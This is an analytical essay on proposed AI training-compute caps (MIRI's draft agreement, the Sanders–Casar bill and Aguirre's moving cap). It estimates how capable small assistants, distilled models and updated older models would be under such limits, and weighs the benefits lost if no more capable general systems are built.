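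MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model, and DeepSeek-R1 appears to exceed it. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. Estimates of training compute are about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1, which suggests that the post-training took several times 10^23 FLOP. Both estimates are rough, so the difference between them is even less certain.

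### The best models below 10^24 and 10^25

Qwen3.5 Flash, from Alibaba, is the best-scoring model that very probably fits under MIRI's cap. It has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. If Alibaba trained it on the 36 trillion tokens reported for the previous generation, pre-training took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Its ECI score is 145, with an interval of 141 to 151, which is entirely above GPT-4o's interval of 127 to 135. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025, also scores 145, though the two models are probably not equally good at everything.

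Its newer relative, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, may be even better. It has 6 billion active parameters, so it would have needed 28 trillion training tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba doesn't give the number of training tokens in its account of the design, but says the model used a third as many as its 397-billion-parameter predecessor and about a ninth of the compute. If the predecessor used 36 trillion tokens, training the new model took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The new model beat its predecessor on 8 of 14 tests and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the others.

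Those tests compare base models, before post-training. The predecessor scores 146 on the ECI in its finished, hosted form, and the new model may not match that. The Qwen team tried one shortcut that hardly affected the base model's scores but clearly reduced quality after post-training.

Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes another strong candidate, a model with about 3 billion active parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Nvidia claims it is more accurate than similar-sized models from OpenAI and Alibaba. Training Instella took about a quarter of that compute, and its data mixtures and training code are public. Its finished version averages 73.2 on tests of instruction-following, reasoning, mathematics, coding and chat, compared with 70.5 for one of Google's small Gemma 4 models and 69.7 for Qwen3.5-4B.

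Several developers have trained models only slightly over the cap:

- Trinity Large, from the American company Arcee, has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). That is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Solar Open, from the Korean company Upstage, has 12 billion and a target of 20 trillion tokens, or 1.4 × 10^24.
- Nvidia's larger model, in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), has 12 billion and trained on 25 trillion, or 1.8 × 10^24.

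A cap of 10^24 would have inconvenienced these developers, but they could have met it by training on fewer tokens. Arcee could have trained the same model on 13 trillion, and the other two could have used 14 trillion. Developers already fit their training to the compute they have when chips are scarce. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) says Upstage chose its model's size to suit the 480 Nvidia B200 chips and roughly three months it had. Nvidia says Nemotron 3 Super is more accurate than gpt-oss-120b on a wide range of tasks, though it used less than two-fifths as much training compute.

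Below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, developers can match the frontier of about a year ago. Kimi K2.6, which is very likely below the threshold, scores slightly higher than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores 150 and would have needed 42 trillion training tokens to cross the threshold. On average, the best open models of 2026 have been four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed ones.

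MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use, so the best assistant available when the cap took effect would be one trained above it, such as a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.6. Models trained below 10^24 FLOP would matter later, when the existing models need replacing.

### What small assistants do well and badly

Google's Gemma 4 gives a clearer picture of everyday ability, because Google tested several sizes in the same way. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) doesn't give the number of tokens each model was trained on, so the second row of the table shows how many tokens each would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. Google describes the pre-training as similar to Gemma 3's. If each Gemma 4 model was trained on about as much text as the Gemma 3 model of similar size, every model in the table except the 31B and the older 27B would be under MIRI's cap, though the 12B would be only just under it. The benchmark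 scores are percentages.

| | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 4.5 billion | 12 billion | 3.8 billion | 31 billion | 27 billion |
| Tokens that would reach 10^24 FLOP | 37 trillion | 14 trillion | 44 trillion | 5.4 trillion | 6.2 trillion |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 69.4 | 77.2 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 67.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 58.6 | 78.8 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 42.4 |
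| LiveCodeBench (short programs) | 52.0 | 72.0 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 29.1 |
| Tau2, retail (customer service) | 67.1 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 86.4 | 6.6 |
| Tau2, telecom (technical support) | 18.4 | 54.4 | 43.0 | 69.3 | 3.1 |
| Terminal Bench Hard (long computer tasks) | 8.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 36.0 | 4.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (obscure expert questions) | – | 5.2 | 8.7 | 19.5 | – |

For ordinary conversation and writing, the best evidence is Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous replies to their own prompt and pick one. In June 2026 the 26B-A4B model had a rating of 1438, against 1508 for Claude Fable 5, the leader. On the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Claude about 60% of the time:

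1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−70 ÷ 400)) = 0.60

Most people would hardly notice a difference of that size in a short exchange. But Arena voters judge what they see, so a model may lose no votes for a wrong fact in a pleasant reply.

The E4B model, which Google can compress to 2.3 gigabytes to fit on a phone, is also good at translating speech in other languages into English text. It averages 38.2 across seven languages on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. It scores highest on Russian (49.4) and lowest on Chinese (21.9).

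A student could get useful help from the 26B-A4B model too. It solved 88.3% of the problems in a 2026 mathematics competition for secondary-school students, and it scored well above GPT-4o on GPQA, where GPT-4o got about half the questions right. But it gets about one in six MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and students are less likely than most users to notice such errors.

Frontier models have a much bigger lead on obscure knowledge. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, its frontier model of November 2025, scored 91.9% on GPQA and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam. The 26B-A4B model is within ten points on GPQA but scores less than a quarter as high on Humanity's Last Exam. MedGemma 27B fell behind in the same way on hard medical questions. A fact that appears only a few times in the training text is hard to store in a small model. Web search doubles the 26B-A4B model's score on Humanity's Last Exam,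 to 17.2%, so an assistant with a search engine would trail frontier models by less than these figures imply.

The quality of coding help also depends on the length of the job. The 26B-A4B model solves over three-quarters of short programming problems but only 14% of harder tasks that it must complete by itself on a command line. The 31B model, which is probably over MIRI's cap, scores more than twice as high on the command-line tasks, though only 3 points higher on the short problems. The smaller model also has more trouble with long documents. It scored 44.1% on a test of finding particular passages in a text of about 128,000 tokens, while the larger one scored 66.4%.

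Reliability is harder to see in an average score. A model that handles 85.5% of retail customers correctly would get through ten in a row without a mistake only about 21% of the time, if its errors are independent. That may be fine for drafting a reply that a person checks, but it isn't good enough for issuing refunds unsupervised. (Aguirre might not mind. An assistant that is weak at long unsupervised work is closer to his idea of a tool.)

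### How much comes from larger teachers

Many small models are good partly because their developers used larger models to train them. Gemma 3 was trained with a larger teacher model, and Gemma 4 with a similar method. The last stage of Instella's training used several teacher models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of training on Claude's outputs.

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had R1 write out solutions to problems, then trained older Qwen2.5 models of various sizes on those solutions. Epoch AI collects the results on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (easier mathematics) and GPQA. The compute figures for the Qwen models assume 18 trillion training tokens each, the number implied by Epoch's estimate for the largest Qwen2.5 model.

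| Model | Training compute without the teacher's (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 4 × 10^24 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7B model would fit under MIRI's cap. It nearly matches R1 on MATH but is far behind on AIME and GPQA. Distillation needs only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, and training the 7B model on that many takes 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, too little to need approval under the draft.

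Epoch estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed severalfold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. The gap between these results suggests that a single benchmark can't measure the saving. Epoch's weak guess is that distillation saves severalfold for broad ability, which is less than the tenfold saving a model would need to make up for having a tenth of the compute. Epoch would be surprised if a model kept the same range of skills when it was a hundred times smaller than the model it was distilled from.

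These comparisons don't show how well the students could have done without a teacher. DeepSeek tested this by training the same 32B Qwen model with lengthy reinforcement learning instead of R1's solutions, and published the result with R1. The model reached 47.0% on AIME (the harder mathematics test), 91.6% on MATH and 55.0% on GPQA (science). The version trained on R1's solutions scored about 26 points higher on AIME, 3 points higher on MATH and 7 points higher on GPQA.

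Using a teacher helped less in a more recent experiment. *Muted Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B in different ways to do office tasks. One version learned by reinforcement, without a teacher. In another, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model scored each token that the small model wrote.

| Training of the same 4B model | OfficeQA Pro | SpreadsheetBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 30.9% |
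| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | **42.4%** | 57.7% |
| Muted distillation from the large model | 37.7% | **60.3%** |

Each method did better on one test. The distilled model used about 9,000 tokens per spreadsheet task, compared with 35,000, so it would cost less to run. Neither method is clearly better overall, because the comparison covers only one student of this size and two kinds of task. Most of the improvement over the untrained model was possible without a teacher.

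Both experiments cover only the last part of training, when the student has already been trained on trillions of tokens. Alibaba used larger Qwen models to write some of the training text for Qwen2.5, so even the version DeepSeek trained without a teacher benefited from larger models. A clean test would train two models from the beginning, one of them on data that no larger model had written, filtered or graded. Nobody seems to have published such a test near 10^24 FLOP.

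Distillation seems to pass on methods better than facts. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably distilled, are often worse than the full-size models at recalling knowledge, although people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports a similar result. This pattern would help explain why Gemma 4's small models are so much better at science problems than at Humanity's Last Exam.

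### If larger models had never existed

Qwen3.5 Flash is good evidence of what a company can train below 10^24 FLOP today, but weak evidence that anyone could have built the same assistant if larger models had never been trained. What companies can train today matters more for judging MIRI's draft, because the draft leaves existing models in use. R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 would remain on people's computers and could still be used to train smaller models, as long as inspectors approved the method. Closed models could be used this way only if their owners kept offering them and permitted it, and no stronger models would become available to replace any of these.

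An earlier cap would have left small models with weaker models to learn from. If states had accepted Miotti and Wasil's limit of 10^24 FLOP when they proposed it in October 2023, GPT-4 would still be one of the strongest models. R1 wouldn't exist, so small models would have learned to reason from GPT-4's answers or by trial and error.

Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, gives a rough minimum for how good an assistant could be without help from a larger model. It took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train, just under the cap, and developers at the time relied much less on text written by AI. Meta reported a score of 68.9% on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. Developers have since learned a lot about data and model design, and some of it didn't depend on having a larger model.

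A higher estimate starts from today's models and subtracts the benefit of distillation from a teacher model. Epoch cites Olmo 3, a fully open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training included other improvements besides distillation, so Epoch treats six as an upper limit on the saving from distillation in that case. At that limit, 10^24 FLOP without a teacher would produce a model at least as capable as 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP with one. Instella and Arcee's Trinity Mini (1.8 × 10^23) used about that much, and Gemma 4 E4B probably did too. A model like E4B answers more science questions correctly than GPT-4o did, but it completes only 8% of the hard command-line tasks.

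Sixfold may be too low, because Olmo 3's competitors had probably also learned from larger models, and the comparison would then miss some of the benefit. If the true figure were thirtyfold, a model trained without a teacher at MIRI's cap would perform more like a distilled model trained with 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less compute than any of the models above used.

Under Aguirre's cap, developers could train new teacher models as large as Grok 4 and distil them into small assistants, but two teacher models of that size would use up all the training compute allowed for one assistant.

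## Whether assistants would stop improving under a cap

A cap limits the compute used to train a new model, but assistants could still improve in three ways. Developers may find ways to train more capable models with the same compute. They may be able to update a model's knowledge, which otherwise ends at the date of its last training text. They can also improve the product around the model, for instance by giving it a search engine or more time to reason. MIRI's draft would deliberately stop progress in the capability of new general models, but it leaves some room for updates and better products. Aguirre's cap leaves room for all three, at least until a regulator lowers it.

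### How fast the compute requirement falls

Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given level of capability with less training compute each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3 a year, or by half every eight months. MIRI cites this figure in its draft. The estimate covers only pre-training and assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI concedes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that, without this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

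*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an Epoch paper from December 2025, gives a newer estimate of about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. It assumes that:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data, and k for how much capability rises with compute. Once k is known, the yearly rise in b gives the rate of progress. But that rate is very sensitive to k, which comes from only 12 models, all versions of Meta's Llama.

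MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. One pair of Alibaba models fits these estimates well. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute.

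Individual trend lines in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and some rest on two or three models. One critic suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, had caused the high figures. Excluding them lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16. It is harder to answer the objections that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and that the analysis leaves out the extra compute newer models use while answering. The analysis gives an overall guess of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's newsletter gives about 10, with an interval from 2 to 50.

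The MIRI figures measure how long it takes someone to reproduce an existing ability with less compute. That may well be easier than reaching a new ability, because the later developer knows the ability is possible, may have read how to achieve it, and can train on the earlier model's answers.

### Closing a 500-fold gap

Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, by Epoch's speculative estimate. That is 500 times MIRI's cap. If the compute requirement keeps falling at a steady rate, the time until a run at the cap produces an equally capable model is:

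years = log(500) ÷ log(yearly reduction factor)

| Yearly reduction | Where the figure comes from | Years to match at 10^24 | Years to match at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 6 times | Epoch's December 2025 paper | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's newsletter | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 16 times | MIRI Technical Governance Team, median | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 60 times | MIRI Technical Governance Team, weighted average | 1.5 | 1.0 |

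The last column uses the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Grok 4 is already under Aguirre's cap, so there is no gap to close.

Grok 4 is fairly easy to match because it was inefficient for its size. Qwen3.5 Flash, which is very probably under MIRI's cap, came within two points of it on Epoch's capability index seven months later. GPT-5 is a better test because it scores higher than Grok 4, and its training used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 66 times the cap. Closing that gap would take 3.8 years at the slowest rate in the table and one year at the fastest.

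Taken at face value, these numbers mean that a cap of 10^24 would delay new assistants by a few years but not stop them from improving. But this assumes that developers would keep finding ways to save compute at the same pace after training runs stopped growing.

Evidence about progress at constant compute is limited. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this pair, Epoch AI calculates that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Both models are under MIRI's cap, so models trained within the cap did improve over those five years. But OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss-20b on the outputs of larger models, which were not subject to a cap.

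### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the strongest reason to doubt the steady rate. They tried to find the inventions behind Ho's estimate, which compounds to a 22,000-fold saving in training compute between 2012 and 2023. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and swapped out its modern parts one at a time. Most parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced. All the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9.

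Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. They describe the compute saved by a new method with a function f(C), where the new method needs C ÷ f(C) FLOP to match the old method's performance with C FLOP. For most changes in method, f stays about the same at every size. For the switch from LSTMs to transformers, f grew in their data from about 6 at 10^15 FLOP to about 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

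Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, they get:

352 (switch to transformers) × 3.7 (better balance of data and parameters) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The compute saving is about 2.1 times a year over the eleven years. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from two changes that save more in larger runs. At 10^16 FLOP, the total saving is only about 20-fold, or 1.3 times a year.

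Over the same period, the compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year. Some of the progress that looks like a steady stream of inventions may therefore come from a couple of inventions whose benefits increased as training runs grew. A cap would end that increase. Gundlach and colleagues say that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

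The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline, which matters for any forecast under a cap. Mixture-of-experts designs roughly halve the compute a transformer needs at any size. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, the compute saving grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers. Rapid progress relative to an old method therefore does not guarantee any improvement over the best models that exist when a cap takes effect.

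*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the extreme case into a formula. People usually assume that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Suppose that it is instead:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is capped at 10 (in arbitrary units), improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until someone raises the cap. The same work also gives a more hopeful explanation of Gundlach's result. Researchers may have invented methods that favour large runs because they expected to do large runs. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for methods that work well at 10^24 FLOP.

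The evidence for scale dependence is limited. Gundlach and colleagues tested LSTMs only below 10^17 FLOP and extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. They didn't test data quality, and their study ends in 2023. Ho and colleagues had allowed for scale dependence in one version of their analysis and found it negligible in published results. Capabilities also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than scale dependence does. On balance, threefold a year is probably too optimistic as a long-run rate for models held at 10^24 FLOP, but no one has measured the rate at that size.

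### Experiments and data under a cap

Researchers also need compute to find better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much was used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

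A team at the University of Chicago's XLab, however, reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Both findings can be true if most innovations are minor and need little compute, while the few that matter most need a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that a method that helps mainly at large scale looks unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers who can't run large ones may never notice it.

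Data may matter more than algorithms. If methods became ten times more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two networks aren't very different. Epoch AI suspects that better data, including text written by other models, accounts for much of the improvement. DistilBERT, a small language model, was an early example of learning from a larger model's output. It kept 97% of that model's performance and took about 3% as much compute to train.

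Training data could still improve in some ways under a cap, since filtering and correcting text helps models of any size. But text generated by larger models would stop getting better once no new larger models were built. A capped developer could probably catch up with the best models that existed when the cap began, especially if their owners let others train on the outputs. To go further, the developer would have to train without outputs from a stronger model, and none of the catch-up estimates measures progress under that condition.

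### The research MIRI would ban

Barnett also helped write MIRI's draft agreement, which doesn't rely on compute limits alone. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient AI chips and into training methods that make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish research that the agreement bans outright. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, which would cover data curation and generation as well as algorithms. MIRI expects the list to contain algorithms from before the agreement, and expects inspectors to treat anything newer as a violation.

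Falling compute requirements could let assistants keep improving under a cap, but they would also make the cap harder to enforce. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in about two and a half years a single H100 could do the work of today's largest unmonitored cluster, which has 16. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong.

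The agreement is meant to stop general models from improving. Scher and colleagues don't expect assistants trained with 10^24 FLOP to keep getting better, and they would regard the agreement as failing if that happened. MIRI hopes that AI becomes dangerous only at some level above the best existing systems, but it doesn't know how far above, so it recommends keeping capabilities below today's frontier as a precaution.

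The table of catch-up times therefore applies to MIRI's plan only until the agreement takes effect, perhaps two years after the draft. If training efficiency rose 16-fold a year, a 10^24 FLOP run could by then match what took 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the time of the draft. At MIRI's threefold rate, it would match 9 × 10^24. After that, new general assistants would remain roughly as capable as before, except for any gains from illegal research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

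### Aguirre's moving cap

New assistants could keep improving under Aguirre's training cap of 10^27 FLOP. No known training run has reached that cap, and better methods would let developers do more below it. Aguirre would allow algorithm research in general and forbid only some intrinsically dangerous kinds of development, such as systems that replicate or improve themselves.

He cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and says a compute limit wouldn't stay useful for long if the same held for the most capable systems. Under the proposal in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, an international agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers can guarantee safety.

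An agency that lowered the cap exactly in step with progress would freeze peak capability just as MIRI would. It would also reach MIRI's number sooner than one might expect:

| Yearly reduction | Cap after 3 years | Years until the cap reaches 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6.4 × 10^25 | 7.5 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^25 | 6.3 |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 3.0 |

Aguirre doesn't say that the agency should do this. But if it didn't, the cap would get looser every year, and he would have to rely more on his other measures. These would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, and require approval before such systems are trained. An assistant could become much better at answering questions without falling under those rules. If it also became good at long unsupervised work, its developer would have to prove that it was safe.

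### Keeping an old model up to date

Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using the assistants that existed before the agreement, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues mention running existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of AI chips. Such a model doesn't get worse, but its training data doesn't cover new laws, drugs or software.

Scher and colleagues count any further training of such a model as post-training, with a limit of 10^23 FLOP. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, the 6 × N × D rule gives:

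10^23 ÷ (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 4.5 × 10^11 tokens

Under the cap, a developer could further train DeepSeek's model on 450 billion tokens, about 3% of the text DeepSeek used in pre-training. The developer wouldn't need approval for up to 45 billion tokens. Models in which every parameter is active can train on fewer tokens with the same compute, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could train on only about 41 billion.

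Experiments suggest that 450 billion tokens are enough for general updating. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues continued training existing models on hundreds of billions of new tokens. They raised the learning rate and lowered it again, and mixed in a small share of the old text so that the models wouldn't forget it. The results matched those of models trained from scratch on the old and new text together. The largest model they tested had 10 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3.

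*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested updating models with 114 monthly snapshots of the public web. With the right schedule, models given continued training predicted new text about as well as models that were repeatedly retrained, using 2.6 times less compute. The snapshots average about 25 billion tokens, so DeepSeek-V3's allowance would cover around 18 of them. The allowance also seems to apply to each run separately, so the draft, read literally, would let a developer do an update every year or so. However, American and Chinese inspectors could refuse a series of runs that looked like one large run split up.

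A model can learn to predict new text well without remembering particular facts from it, and it often can't answer a question about a fact it has read only once. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), Yang, Band and colleagues started with 1.3 million tokens of articles and books and used another language model to rewrite their contents in many ways, producing 455 million tokens. After training on these, a small Llama model correctly answered 56% of multiple-choice questions about the texts without access to them, up from about 39%. At the same ratio of 350 to 1, an allowance of 450 billion tokens would cover about 1.3 billion tokens of original text, or something like a million long news articles, so a developer would have to choose the texts with some care.

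Retrieval is cheaper than changing the model and works better for recent facts. Software looks up relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions about news from after its training.

| Method | Correct answers on recent news |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 48% |
| Further training on the documents | 50% |
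| Further training on several paraphrases of the documents | 59% |
| Retrieval from the documents | **88%** |

Retrieval was easy here because the right documents were in a small collection. On the open web, a model also has to work out which pages are reliable. Search also doesn't make a model fluent in a subject missing from its training data, such as a new programming language, so continued training is more useful when a task requires using many unfamiliar facts at once.

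A company could also keep a small assistant current by training a new model just below 10^24 FLOP every year on fresh text, using approved methods. MIRI estimates that each run would cost around a million dollars. The new model's knowledge would be as recent as any other model's, even if it reasoned no better than its predecessor.

Owners of existing models would be worse off during the Sanders–Casar pause. Nobody could fine-tune a model above the bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so retrieval would be the only way to give such a model information about new events. Aguirre's cap would rarely prevent updates, even though it counts the original training together with the update. For DeepSeek-V3, the total would be less than a hundredth of the limit.

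### Better products around the same model

The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 showed how much a model can gain from working through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, though each answer costs much more. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run in either mode, scored 50 with reasoning and 41 without it on the index used in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

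Adding this ability to an older model can take very little training. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 worked solutions. If each solution had 10,000 tokens and was used five times in training, that took about 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval. They then made the finished model reason for longer by preventing it from answering too soon. This raised its score on a mathematics competition from 50% to 57% with no further training, but the gains soon levelled off. The worked solutions came from a Google model, so this too was partly learning from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning on the scale of DeepSeek-R1's would probably exceed the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP.

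Tools also help. SWE-agent, a 2024 system from Princeton, gave GPT-4 Turbo simplified commands for viewing and editing code. The model then fixed 18% of 300 real software bugs, compared with 11% with only an ordinary command line. Google's co-mathematician, described earlier, more than doubled its base model's score on hard mathematics problems by adding software and time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys such improvements. Most of them helped as much on the relevant benchmark as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some as much as a twentyfold increase.

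Those multipliers can't simply be combined. A benchmark usually favours the improvement its developers had in mind, and an assistant that already searches, reasons and runs code has less to gain from each improvement. Asking a model for a hundred attempts helps most when there is a way to check which one is right, such as tests for code. It helps much less with advice about a family dispute. Even so, product development around a fixed model could probably continue for years, because many organisations have barely connected the models they already have to their own records and software. Penda's clinics, for instance, got more out of an unchanged GPT-4o through faster software and better coaching.

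Price would limit how much users benefit from longer reasoning. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites a finding that the cost of a given benchmark performance has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold and competition and better chips for the rest. MIRI's draft would stop most research into better chips, so answers would get cheaper more slowly. Aguirre's proposal has no such ban, and its speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s wouldn't constrain an ordinary assistant, since a model with 37 billion active parameters could write over a billion tokens a second within that limit.

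It isn't entirely clear how much product work MIRI's draft would allow. Scher and colleagues would not require approval for techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. But they write in their notes on the research ban that it would also have to cover advances in inference algorithms. An engineer would be allowed to connect an old model to a clinic's appointment system, but a researcher who found a much better way for any model to search through possible answers might be breaking the agreement, even if she never trained anything.

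## How much benefit depends on systems above the caps

Under MIRI's draft, weather models, most protein models and every existing assistant would stay available, but new general models would largely stop improving. How much benefit would be lost depends on where AI's future benefits come from. Aguirre expects most of them to come from narrow tools and from models much like today's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expect the largest benefits to come from much more capable general systems, and they worry about the people who will die before those benefits arrive.

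### The case for making do with tools

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre asks how much of AI's promise would survive without superintelligence, and answers that "we may lose surprisingly little." His argument has four premises:

- People have barely begun to use the AI systems they already have.
- The best AI for many scientific tasks is narrow and needs little compute.
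- Human scientists with such tools can do the research that matters.
- Any benefit that tools can't provide can wait until someone knows how to build AGI safely.

Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks that GPT-4 and its contemporaries could drive 20 or 30 years of growth even if nobody ever trained a larger language model. But Webb assumed that companies would keep developing models of that size, which Aguirre's cap would allow and MIRI's wouldn't. Aguirre's example of a narrow tool is AlphaFold, which he says took a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. That is about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/5,000 of MIRI's cap.

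Aguirre accepts that cures would arrive later and considers this a real loss. He still thinks waiting is justified, because society may not survive a rush to AGI and could build it later.

His notes contain two reservations that weaken the argument. First, a fairly small system can drive a car tolerably well, but driving safely requires broad knowledge of the world, so a narrow task may still need a general model. Second, it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous, which would limit how good general tools can get while remaining tools.

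MIRI acknowledges that a threshold set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table," and Scher and colleagues would let the agreement's governing body adjust the thresholds as it learns more. MIRI's case requires only that the danger outweigh the lost value. Evidence that tools are enough would strengthen that case, but the case doesn't depend on tools being enough.

### The case for systems that do research

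Amodei set out the opposing view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He argues that a large share of progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make many more of them. He has in mind AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including planning experiments and directing laboratory work, rather than a tool for analysing data. He calls this "powerful AI" and expects most of the medical benefits within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, sums up the vision as a century of scientific progress in a decade.

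Two years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He now counts from the present, so he seems to think powerful AI is close. He adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

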